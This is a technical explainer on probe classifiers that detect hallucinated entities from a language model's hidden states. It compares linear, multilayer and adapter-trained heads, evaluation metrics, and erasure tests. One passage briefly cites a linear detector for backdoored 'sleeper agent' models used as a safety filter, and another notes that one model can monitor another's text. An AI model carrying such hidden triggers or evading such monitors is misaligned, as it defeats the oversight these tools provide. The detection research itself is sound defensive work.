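# Linear, nonlinear and fine-tuned probe heads for hallucination detection

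## How a hallucination probe works and how the three kinds of head differ

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that predicts which parts of a text are false from the internal activity of a large language model. Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and a reader can rarely tell an invented citation from a real one by looking at it. Checking every claim against outside sources works but is slow and expensive. A probe uses numbers that the model computes anyway, and it can score the text while the model is still writing it.

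Researchers build hallucination probes in three main forms: logistic regression on the language model's unaltered activations, a small neural network on the same activations, and a classifier trained together with small changes to the language model itself. Each form has more freedom to fit the training data than the one before, which often improves the test score. It is less certain that the improvement holds on other text, and even harder to establish what it shows about the language model.

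### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much probe research uses Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an average of a little under four characters per token in English. A name or date therefore often spans several tokens.

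The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model there are 32 layers, and the vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, set out:

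h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs for it. At first, this vector does little more than identify the token. Thirty layers later, it also reflects the preceding sentences, associations the layers have added, and the model's preparation for the next token. A probe takes hidden states as its input. Since a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, a probe can score a token without waiting for the rest of the sentence.

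### From text to training data

"Hallucination" covers many kinds of error, but a classifier needs a definition that an annotator can apply token by token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) targets fabricated entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, whereas a claim may spread over a whole sentence and become checkable only at the end. The definition also covers real entities that don't fit their context. For example, a real university is an error if the person in question never studied there.

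Some errors contain no single false entity. When a text linked two real things by a false relation, for example, the annotator in this study often marked an entire clause. The definition excludes faulty reasoning and contradictions of a user-supplied document.

To make the training data, the researchers had each language model write long, detailed answers to prompts about specialist topics, famous people, court cases and research literature. They gave each answer to a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They discarded any span that did not match the original text word for word. They then labelled each token 1 if it was part of a hallucinated entity, and 0 if it was part of a supported entity or outside any entity. Each training example pairs a token's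 hidden state with its label.

Annotation cost about $0.70 per answer, and the labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with the automatic label on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted 904 known errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the annotator caught 729 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. The researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a hallucination, so a true but obscure fact can be labeled as one. A probe trained on these labels partly learns which claims are hard to confirm on the web.

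Copying an entity's label onto each of its tokens adds another kind of noise. The median entity in the Llama data is five tokens long, and often only one of them is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues addressed this by adding a training loss term that scores each entity by its highest-scoring token. They also gave tokens inside entities ten times the weight of the far more numerous tokens outside.

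*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a token-level detector as a function that maps a question and a response to a sequence of scores between 0 and 1, one per token. An answer-level detector gives the whole answer a single score. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the usual baseline, in which the researcher picks one layer and one token position and trains a linear classifier on that hidden state alone. The position may be before the answer begins, so that the probe predicts an error in advance, or near the end of the finished answer.

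Answer-level labels are easier to produce, because a grader can compare a short answer with a known one. For their trivia questions, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This makes the labels reliable, but it also removes questions the model gets right only some of the time, whose answers are probably the hardest to classify. Other studies use a paired-example setting, with ready-made correct and incorrect answers that the model did not generate.

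### Three heads

The part of a probe that turns a hidden state into a score is its head. The simplest is the linear head:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector with one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single offset. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, an input of 2 gives 0.88 and an input of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty of −log p on each token with label 1 and −log(1 − p) on each token with label 0. This is ordinary logistic regression. The language model is frozen, so training does not change its weights. Obeso and colleagues placed the head 95% of the way through the model's layers, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model.

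A multilayer head puts a small neural network between the hidden state and the score. With one hidden layer it is:

p = σ(v·ReLU(Uh + c) + b)

The matrix U forms many weighted sums of h, and c adds an offset to each. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and v combines the results. Without ReLU, the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the head would be linear.

A nonlinear head can separate some patterns that a linear head cannot. Suppose that two features of the hidden state, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and that an item is an error exactly when they differ. The errors are then (1,0) and (0,1), and the correct items are (0,0) and (1,1). In any weighted sum, the two errors' scores add up to the same total as the two correct items' scores, so no linear head can score both errors above both correct items. Two ReLU units are enough to separate them, because ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b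 − a) equals 1 for the errors and 0 for the correct items. Whether real hidden states encode factual errors in such a pattern has to be tested empirically.

Published heads vary in size. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) tests one with a single layer of 256 ReLU units. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) uses a deeper network that shrinks the vector in several steps, and trains it on the same kind of entity labels while keeping the language model frozen.

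An adapter-trained head returns to the linear formula and changes its input:

p = σ(w·h′ + b)

The hidden state h′ comes from a modified language model. The modification is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to fine-tune large models cheaply. Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, each of which multiplies an incoming vector x. LoRA leaves the original matrix W frozen and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

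Wx becomes Wx + BAx

If W takes k numbers in and gives d numbers out, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where the rank r is small. A compresses the input to r numbers and B expands them again, so the adapter's output depends on only those r numbers. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first and h′ equals h. The design of Obeso and colleagues puts adapters in every layer before the head and trains them together with the head, using an extra term that limits how far the language model drifts.

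A linear or multilayer head on frozen states can use only the information already in the hidden state h. Adapters can change which earlier tokens the model attends to and what each layer computes from them, so the new hidden state h′ may contain information that h lacked. A linear head's success on h′ therefore doesn't show that a linear head could have predicted error from the original model's hidden states.

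### Counting the parameters

For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear head has 4,096 weights and one offset, or 4,097 parameters in all. A multilayer head with 256 hidden units has 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 weights in U, 256 offsets in c, 256 weights in v and one final offset, for a total of 1,049,089.

An adapter for a matrix with k inputs and d outputs has r × k parameters in A and d × r in B, or r × (k + d) in total. Each layer of the model has seven such matrices. The key and value matrices are smaller than the rest because this model computes only 8 sets of keys and values for its 32 attention heads, which reduces each matrix's output from 4,096 numbers to 1,024.

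| Matrix in each layer | Inputs | Outputs | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 × r |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 × r |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 × r |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 × r |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 × r |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 × r |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 × r |
| Total | | | 81,920 × r |

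*Turbo Connection* (2026), a paper on an unrelated change to the same model, gives the same total per layer. At rank 16, each layer needs 1,310,720 adapter parameters, and 32 layers need 41,943,040. *L1RA* (2025), which compares ways of allotting rank, lists 41.94 million for this configuration. A head at layer 30 does not use the layers above it, and adapters on thirty layers have 39.3 million parameters. Both totals are about 40 million, which is roughly half a percent of the language model's parameters, about forty times as many as the multilayer head has, and about ten thousand times as many as the linear head has.

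Rank 16 is only an example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it as a default and gives 8 to 64 as the typical range, which would mean 21 million to 168 million parameters for this model. The count also depends on which matrices are adapted. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which would take 13.6 million parameters here at rank 16, while Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, advises adapting all the matrices.

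Parameter counts are a rough guide to capacity, the range of labellings that a head can fit. Regularization, which penalizes large weights or abrupt changes in output, narrows that range without removing parameters. The amount of data matters just as much, because a linear head with 4,097 parameters can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred hidden states, even a random one.

### AUROC and R@0.1

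Every head produces scores, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before it counts as an alarm. Two common measures avoid committing to one fixed cut-off. Consider fifteen entities, five of them false, with these scores:

- False entities: 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30
- Correct entities: 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02

AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Five false entities and ten correct ones make 50 pairs. The false entities at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all ten correct ones, the one at 0.70 scores higher than nine, the one at 0.55 higher than eight and the one at 0.30 higher than six. The false entity therefore ranks higher in 43 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking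 gives 1.

R@0.1 is the share of errors caught when 10% of correct items are wrongly flagged. With ten correct entities, that allows one false alarm. The cut-off can drop to just above 0.60, where it flags the correct entity at 0.80 and three of the five errors, so R@0.1 is 0.6. These invented numbers are close to real ones. On long answers by the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the linear head of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.85 and an R@0.1 of 0.59.

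A small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in R@0.1. Suppose the two highest-scoring correct entities had scored 0.99 and 0.97 instead of 0.80 and 0.60. AUROC would fall to 38 out of 50, or 0.76, but R@0.1 would fall to zero, because the probe would raise two false alarms before it flagged a real hallucination. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while R@0.1 depends on the top, which is the part that matters to anyone who has to act on the alarms.

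Neither measure reflects how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 entities are false, a detector with an R@0.1 of 0.6 catches 60 errors and raises 90 false alarms, so three in five alarms are wrong. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, captures this. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports it along with recall, the share of errors caught, and F1, which combines the two. These three measures depend on the chosen cut-off and on the mix of true and false items, so they are harder to compare across studies.

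To evaluate token-level probes, Obeso and colleagues gave each entity the highest score of any token inside it and ranked only the entities that their annotator had marked. The result therefore excludes alarms on ordinary words between entities, though a user would see them. Longer entities may also score slightly higher, since a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher.

### Detecting and interpreting

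A score of 0.86 can serve two purposes, one of which is catching errors. A detector used for that purpose should be judged by its mistakes on new text. If it ranks answers equally well on next month's questions, in both medicine and law, it is a good detector, whatever its scores are based on.

Researchers who train a probe as a scientific instrument want to learn whether the language model represents the falsehood of its own statements. Whether the probe can support a conclusion about this depends on what its score is based on. Suppose a probe has learned only that exact page numbers in citations of obscure articles are usually invented. It would catch many errors, even in new text, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the model registers that a particular citation is false, because a reader without access to the hidden states could apply the same rule.

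Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. High accuracy shows that a classifier can decode a property from the hidden states, but not that the model uses that property, because later layers may ignore it and an expressive probe may compute it from other features. They still regard detection as a legitimate use of probes. Their example is a linear detector for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, and it can serve as a safety filter without an explanation of why it works.

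Obeso and colleagues fitted adapter-trained heads to five language models and tested each on text written by the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model figure. This is useful for detection because one model can monitor another. But it makes the probes harder to treat as evidence that a model is aware of its own errors, because the monitoring model has no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. The researchers conclude that their probes mostly capture signs of factuality that models share. Those signs could include the monitoring model's own knowledge of the subject or features of the wording that accompany risky claims, and AUROC alone is not enough to distinguish them.

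The more capacity a head has, the harder it is to distinguish information already in the hidden states from what the head learned in training. A linear head on frozen states can do little more than weight existing features, though with 4,096 weights it can still fit a coincidental pattern. A multilayer head can combine features into one that no single direction represented, and adapters can change the hidden states to fit the labels. To interpret a gain, researchers therefore need comparisons beyond the test score, such as control tasks, which measure how well the same head fits random but consistent labels.

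## Linear heads: what it means for error to be readable along one direction

A linear head computes w·h, which depends only on how far the hidden state h extends in the direction of w. Differences between hidden states at right angles to w don't change the score, so every linear head that works detects error along one direction, even if it gives weight to all 4,096 entries of h. However, many directions work to some degree, and the usual methods of choosing one give different results. When a more complex head scores higher, a better choice of direction might therefore have produced the same gain.

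### Three ways to choose a direction

The simplest method involves no optimization. Averaging the hidden states of the false training items gives μ₁, averaging those of the correct items gives μ₀, and subtracting gives the mean difference:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

The head then scores each item by δ·h. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark proposed this as an alternative to logistic regression in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements.

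The mean difference ignores how hidden states scatter around their averages. The covariance matrix Σ records that scatter. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of h, and its other cells show how strongly each pair of entries rises and falls together. Fisher's discriminant, which dates from 1936, uses Σ to correct the direction:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here Σ is the covariance within each class, which the method assumes is the same for false and correct items. Along any direction w, the two classes' average scores lie w·δ apart, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. The separation in standard deviations is therefore:

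d = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Fisher's direction maximizes d. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, it also gives the highest AUROC of any linear head, because AUROC then equals Φ(d/√2). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and the √2 appears because the difference between two randomly drawn scores has twice the variance of one score. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) also recommends this direction for ranking. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes that the mean difference is a special case of Fisher's discriminant, since Σ⁻¹δ points the same way as δ when all entries vary equally and independently.

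Logistic regression adjusts w to reduce the loss on the labelled items, without estimating the class means or covariances. The items that are hardest to classify have the most influence on w. If the two classes are normally distributed with equal covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data gives Fisher's direction, but for other distributions it may give a better one.

Researchers usually add an L2 penalty, a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which also changes the direction of w. Suppose training starts with all weights at zero and the offset b set to match π, the share of false items. The first gradient step adds a multiple of each false item's hidden state to w and subtracts a multiple of each correct item's. These contributions average to π(1 − π)δ, so the step follows the mean difference exactly. A very heavy penalty keeps w close to zero, so it never gets far from that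 direction. A lighter penalty lets training adjust w to use correlations between entries, including correlations that exist only in the training sample.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, h₁ and h₂. The mean states for false and correct items differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The second entry has the same distribution for false and correct items, so on its own it gives an AUROC of 0.5.

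The mean-difference head uses h₁ alone. The classes lie one standard deviation apart, and the AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76.

Fisher's direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), so the score is h₁ − 0.9h₂. The mean scores of the two classes still differ by 1, because h₂ has the same mean in both, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The classes are now 1/√0.19 = 2.29 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(1.62), or about 0.95.

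For example, h₁ might reflect both falsehood and the topic of the sentence, while h₂ reflects only the topic. Subtracting most of h₂ would then cancel the variation due to topic and make falsehood easier to detect. Although h₂ looks useless, using it raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95, and the head is still a weighted sum. A large gain over the mean difference is therefore not evidence of nonlinear structure.

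The example also shows that the direction that best detects errors may not best describe how the model represents falsehood. Here (1, −0.9) is the better detector, but false and correct items differ, on average, only in h₁, so a researcher studying the representation might prefer (1, 0). In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark use a similar case to illustrate a weakness of logistic regression, whose direction tilts away from the feature of interest to avoid interference from another. In their experiments, the mean-difference direction classified statements about as accurately as the regression direction and had more causal influence on the model's output.

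The directions can differ far more in real hidden states than in this example, where the angle between them is 42 degrees. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares them for a different property, which of two conflicting instructions a model obeys. All three methods separated the two outcomes cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, but their directions had low average cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones). It was 0.022 between the mean difference and its covariance-corrected version, 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected version and logistic regression. A good score along one direction therefore doesn't show that it is the only direction for that property.

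### The difficulty of estimating covariance

In two dimensions, Σ contains three distinct numbers. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, it contains about 8.4 million, and researchers typically have only a few thousand labelled examples to train a probe. With fewer than 4,096 examples, the estimated matrix has no variance in some directions, so it has no inverse. With somewhat more examples, an inverse exists, but it gives great weight to directions whose variance happens to be small in the sample.

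In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied eleven language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and come with correct and incorrect answers. For nine of the models, they report both the mean difference on standardized hidden states and Fisher's discriminant without a correction for small samples. The mean difference scored between 0.72 and 0.91. Fisher's discriminant, which is the best linear direction in theory, scored lower in all nine, though only by 0.002 in one. In the smallest model, GPT-2, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.72 for the mean difference.

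The discriminant's score recovered when it had fewer parameters to estimate. Cho and colleagues compressed the hidden states of Qwen2-7B to eight dimensions chosen for their covariance with the labels, so Σ had only 36 distinct entries. The discriminant then scored 0.913, as did a classifier based on the distance to each class mean, and logistic regression scored 0.910.

Shrinkage is a way to keep all the dimensions. It replaces the estimated covariance matrix with a blend:

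(1 − λ)Σ + λs²I

Here I is the identity matrix, s² is the average variance, and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the result is Fisher's discriminant, and at λ = 1 it is the mean difference. Intermediate values keep strong correlations and discount the many weak ones that cannot be estimated reliably from a small sample. The L2 penalty on logistic regression makes a similar compromise.

### Results from three models and three datasets

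Jungseob Lee, Jaehyung Seo and Heuiseok Lim compared all these heads in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and three datasets of ready-made answers: 4,135 items from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from the dialogue part of HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial, a set of information-seeking conversations. Each head read the hidden state of the last token, at the layer that worked best for that model and dataset. The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set, and are averaged over the nine pairs of model and dataset.

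| Head | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference alone | 0.834 |
| Mean difference plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without regularization | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Multilayer head with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

The multilayer head scored within 0.002 of the L2-regularized regression in each of the nine combinations, sometimes above it and sometimes below. It has roughly 250 times as many parameters and can combine entries nonlinearly, but it did not perform consistently better on these data.

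An AUROC of 0.834 means that the mean difference puts 166 of every 1,000 pairs of false and correct items in the wrong order, while the L2-regularized head misorders 48. Using directions other than δ therefore removes more than two thirds of the mistakes. Lee, Seo and Lim conclude that a single mean shift overwhelmingly dominates the signal, but the data better support the conclusion that nearly all of the usable signal is linear and a good part of it depends on correlations between entries, as in the two-dimensional example.

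Shrinkage supports this interpretation, since it closes 73% of the AUROC gap between the mean difference and the L2-regularized regression: (0.920 − 0.834) / (0.952 − 0.834) = 0.73. The authors call this the "Fisher LDA gap", which may confuse readers because the lower score comes from the raw mean difference, not Fisher's discriminant. They attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of estimating covariance. When they rescaled the hidden states to have equal variance in every direction before fitting the regression, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, presumably because the rescaling magnified directions that contained little but noise.

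#### The effect of the L2 penalty

The penalty's contribution is less certain. Unregularized regression scores 0.928 in the main comparison but 0.950 in the same paper's neuron-selection experiment, which also averages over nine combinations. The gain from regularization is therefore either 0.024 or 0.002, depending on which score is used.

A comparison on instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, is more informative. A setting C controls the strength of the penalty. Smaller values mean a heavier penalty, and common software defaults to 1. The linear head scored 0.935 at C = 1 and 0.957 at C = 0.001, while a multilayer head scored 0.950. Nonlinearity would appear to add 0.015 if the linear head were left at the default, but with the heavier penalty the linear head was 0.007 ahead. The apparent gain would therefore have come from a poorly tuned baseline.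 The same concern applies to SAPLMA, an early hallucination detector with a small neural network as its head. It scored 0.919 on the base models, below the well-regularized linear head.

#### Twelve other designs

Lee, Seo and Lim also built twelve alternatives to the linear head. One only aligns one dataset's hidden states with another's, so it has no score within a dataset. The other eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890, all well below 0.952.

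These twelve alternatives are much weaker evidence about nonlinearity than the direct comparison with the 256-unit head. Most of them discard much of the hidden state before classifying it. One uses only twelve numbers describing how the length of the vector changes from layer to layer, and another uses only 256 scores for words in the vocabulary. Just two of the twelve have a neural network as their classifier, and the rest end in logistic regression. There is also an unexplained drop from 0.941 for a linear head on the middle layer to 0.870 for one on three concatenated layers that include it. More inputs can harm a head with limited training data, but a loss this large suggests that the settings did not suit the larger input.

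#### Where the signal lies

Error can be readable along one direction even when the signal is spread across many entries of the hidden state. A head restricted to 100 randomly chosen entries reached 0.840, slightly more than the mean difference over all entries. With 200 selected entries, about 5% of the total, it reached 0.933. When the researchers repeated the selection on different parts of the data, only four of the top twenty entries appeared every time.

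The signal also extends over several neighbouring layers. The best layer varied from 12 to 18 depending on the model and dataset. Always using the middle layer gave a score of 0.941, and using the last gave 0.918. The paper's method, LayerMix, chooses five layers by cross-validation on the training data and averages the scores of five linear heads. It reached 0.954, only 0.002 better than the best single layer, but it does not require identifying that layer in advance. Across 25 models, the single-layer score on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.865 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.979 for one with 70 billion.

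### What happens when the mean difference is removed

Lee, Seo and Lim subtracted each hidden state's component along the mean difference, δ, and trained a new linear head on the result. AUROC fell to 0.499 on average, with a range of 0.490 to 0.506. They take this to confirm that the mean difference is necessary for detection.

For a linear head, however, this result follows from the algebra. Subtracting the component along δ makes the two classes' average hidden states identical, and a logistic regression cannot learn to distinguish classes with identical averages.

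Let m be the average hidden state that the two training classes now share, and let π be the fraction of items that are false. An item's score before the sigmoid is s = w·h + b. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) if the item is false and log(1 + e^s) if it is correct. Both functions are convex, meaning that their graphs curve upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The average score is c = w·m + b in both classes, so for any weights w:

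average loss ≥ π log(1 + e^(−c)) + (1 − π) log(1 + e^c)

The right-hand side is the loss of a head with zero weights and offset c, so no choice of weights can do better. Because the curves are strictly convex, weights that give items different scores do strictly worse, and with any L2 penalty the only optimum is w = 0. This head gives every item the same score, in both training and new data, so its AUROC is 0.5. The small deviations in the study presumably occur because numerical optimization stops just short of the exact solution.

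*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts such as gender from a model's internal vectors, proves that when the class means are equal, no linear head can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. It also proves that if zero weights are optimal for logistic regression, the class means must be equal. A linear head can therefore improve on a constant guess exactly when the class means differ. This holds for any property, so removing the mean difference always makes the property unreadable to a newly trained linear head. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) lists this operation, which it calls Mean Projection, among methods with the same guarantee.

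Lee, Seo and Lim estimated δ separately within each training fold, which guarantees the outcome because the head then trains on exactly the data whose means they have equalized. They stress that they did this to avoid an artificial result. He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn about such checks in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a paper on the privacy of medical images. They write that a fitted logistic probe scores exactly 0.5 "by construction" on the data used for the erasure, and that this score provides no evidence about new data.

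The drop can be misleading, as the two-dimensional example shows. Removing the component along (1, 0) leaves only h₂, and AUROC falls to 0.5. Yet h₁ did not supply the whole signal, since h₁ alone gave 0.76 and the two entries together gave 0.95. Removing the best direction, (1, −0.9), lowers AUROC less, to 0.63, because the means still differ along the remaining direction, (0.9, 1).

Cho and colleagues found the same contrast in real models. A method that searches for the most damaging direction to remove lowered AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models. AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds of removing the direction found by a trained classifier. They caution that erasure cannot show how many dimensions the signal occupies, since removing one direction is always enough for a property with two classes. They still treat the drop to chance as proof that the direction is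 necessary, but the theorem supports this only for linear heads.

#### A test that could find a nonlinear signal

A nonlinear signal can exist even when the two classes have equal means. In the earlier pattern, where an item is an error exactly when two features differ, both classes have the same average, yet a small multilayer head separates them perfectly. A researcher could test for such a signal in real hidden states by removing the mean difference and then training a multilayer head on the result. A score well above 0.5 would show that some of the signal does not depend on the mean shift. A score near 0.5 would also be informative, because no theorem guarantees it.

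The appendices of *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* do not include this test. They compare multilayer and linear heads on the complete hidden states, where nonlinearity adds almost nothing to the linear head's score. That result is what matters for detection, but it does not show whether the hidden states also contain a nonlinear signal that duplicates the linear one, because such a signal would not raise the score.

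Lee, Seo and Lim also point out that the covariance matrices of false and correct items have nearly identical eigenvalues (the variances along each matrix's main axes), with a correlation above 0.96 between the two sets. But two matrices can have the same eigenvalues and different axes. Suppose two entries have a correlation of 0.9 among false items and −0.9 among correct ones, with equal means and variances. The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1 in both classes, and no linear head can separate false items from correct ones. Yet checking whether the two entries have the same sign would classify about 86% of items correctly.

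Cho and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they gave each class its own covariance matrix, which produces a curved boundary. With eight dimensions on Qwen2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.921. This gain is small and may be due to chance, since the scores varied by nearly 0.04 from fold to fold.

#### Changing the hidden states during generation

Interventions on the language model provide evidence beyond the theorem. Lee, Seo and Lim added multiples of the mean difference to the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B at layer 18 while the model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy changed by 0.058 between the two ends of the range they tried. The direction of the regression weights had a weaker, irregular effect, and ten random directions had no systematic effect. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding that the mean difference influences the output more than the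 regression weights do, but the result comes from one model and one dataset.

Cho and colleagues had more success steering with regression weights. In Qwen2-7B, steering along them lowered the error rate from 61% to 52%, while random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. They graded the answers by counting words shared with reference answers, which is a crude measure of truth. Both studies suggest that the model's later computations use something along these directions, but neither shows that it is the model's own judgement that a statement is false.

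### From ready-made answers to generated text

All the linear-head scores so far in this section come from the paired-example setting, where the ready-made false answers may differ from correct ones in style as well as in truth. Length does not explain the results, since a classifier given only the answer's length scored between 0.511 and 0.610 on the three datasets. Lee, Seo and Lim acknowledge that they cannot rule out other confounds without testing on generated text.

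They report one small pilot of that kind, using 817 answers that an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B wrote to TruthfulQA questions, 370 of them hallucinated. The mean difference computed from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the generated ones, no better than chance. It was also almost perpendicular to the mean difference computed from the generated answers themselves, with a cosine similarity of −0.095. They compare the 0.477 with an AUROC of 0.943 for the best head on ready-made answers. It would be fairer to measure the drop to chance from about 0.82, which the mean difference alone reached on TruthfulQA in the base models.

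Cho and colleagues found a smaller drop on multiple-choice questions, where grading is exact. Their detector for Qwen2-7B scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model chose itself.

Such failures concern directions learned from ready-made answers, so generated text may still carry a linear signal. The linear head of Obeso and colleagues, trained on long generated answers, reached 0.85. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, also found that a lightweight probe works on long texts. It needs only one generated answer and performed comparably to methods that use more compute to sample many. Error can be linearly readable in both ready-made and generated answers, but along a different direction in each.

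The direction also changes between sets of ready-made answers. In the study by Lee, Seo and Lim, the cosine similarity between the mean differences of two datasets averaged 0.116, compared with about 0.013 for random directions in a space of this size. Two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question had a similarity of 0.849. Lee, Seo and Lim infer that different types of hallucination have different directions, and that formatting is not the main cause of the differences. But the two halves of TruthfulQA share both a format and a type of error, so their high similarity fits either explanation. Comparing the same type of error in different formats would help separate the two.

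A linear head needs labelled examples from the kind of text it will monitor, and a few hundred may not be enough. For Mistral 7B, heads trained first on another dataset and then on 500 examples from the new one averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for heads trained on the new dataset from the start.

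## Multilayer heads: is there structure that a linear head misses?

The multilayer head in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* scored within 0.002 of a well-regularized linear head on ready-made answers. Other researchers have repeated the comparison on smaller samples, on answers the language model wrote itself, and on single tokens in long texts, and some report large gains from the hidden layer. Whether those gains are credible depends partly on what a hidden layer could contribute.

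### Familiar entities and confident wording

Suppose that error depends on two features of the hidden state. The first, f, is 1 if the entity is familiar (common in the language model's training data) and 0 otherwise. The second, c, is 1 if the wording is confident and 0 if it is hesitant. Error could depend on these features in at least two ways.

Under an exclusive-or rule, the pattern introduced with the multilayer head, a claim is false when it has either confident wording or a familiar entity, but not both. Confident wording about an unfamiliar entity signals that the claim is invented, and hesitant wording about a familiar entity signals that this particular detail is wrong. Under a conjunction rule, only confident claims about unfamiliar entities are false.

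| Entity | Wording | Exclusive-or rule | Conjunction rule | c − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Hesitant | Correct | Correct | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | Confident | False | False | 1 |
| Familiar | Hesitant | False | Correct | −1 |
| Familiar | Confident | Correct | Correct | 0 |

A linear head gives each claim the score w₁f + w₂c. Under the exclusive-or rule, the two kinds of false claim score w₁ and w₂, and the two kinds of correct claim score 0 and w₁ + w₂. If w₁ is positive, the false claim at w₁ ranks above the correct one at 0, but the false claim at w₂ ranks below the correct one at w₁ + w₂. If w₁ is negative, both comparisons reverse, and if it is zero, both are ties, which count as half right. The other two comparisons depend on the sign of w₂ in the same way. When all four kinds of claim are equally common, half of the comparisons are therefore right for any weights, so every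 linear head has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, compared with 1 for the two ReLU units described earlier.

The conjunction rule needs no hidden layer. The score c − f is 1 for the false claims and at most 0 for the correct ones, so a linear head can rank them perfectly. Many feature interactions are of this kind, with a warning sign that matters only in a certain context. A multilayer head therefore has a large advantage only if the same feature indicates error in one context and correctness in another.

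Even then, the linear head's AUROC rarely drops to 0.5, because real data are seldom so evenly balanced. If 80% of the false claims are confident ones about unfamiliar entities, the score c − f has an AUROC of 0.8 under the exclusive-or rule. A linear head can therefore score well even when the pattern is nonlinear, and the only way to detect the pattern is to compare linear and nonlinear heads directly.

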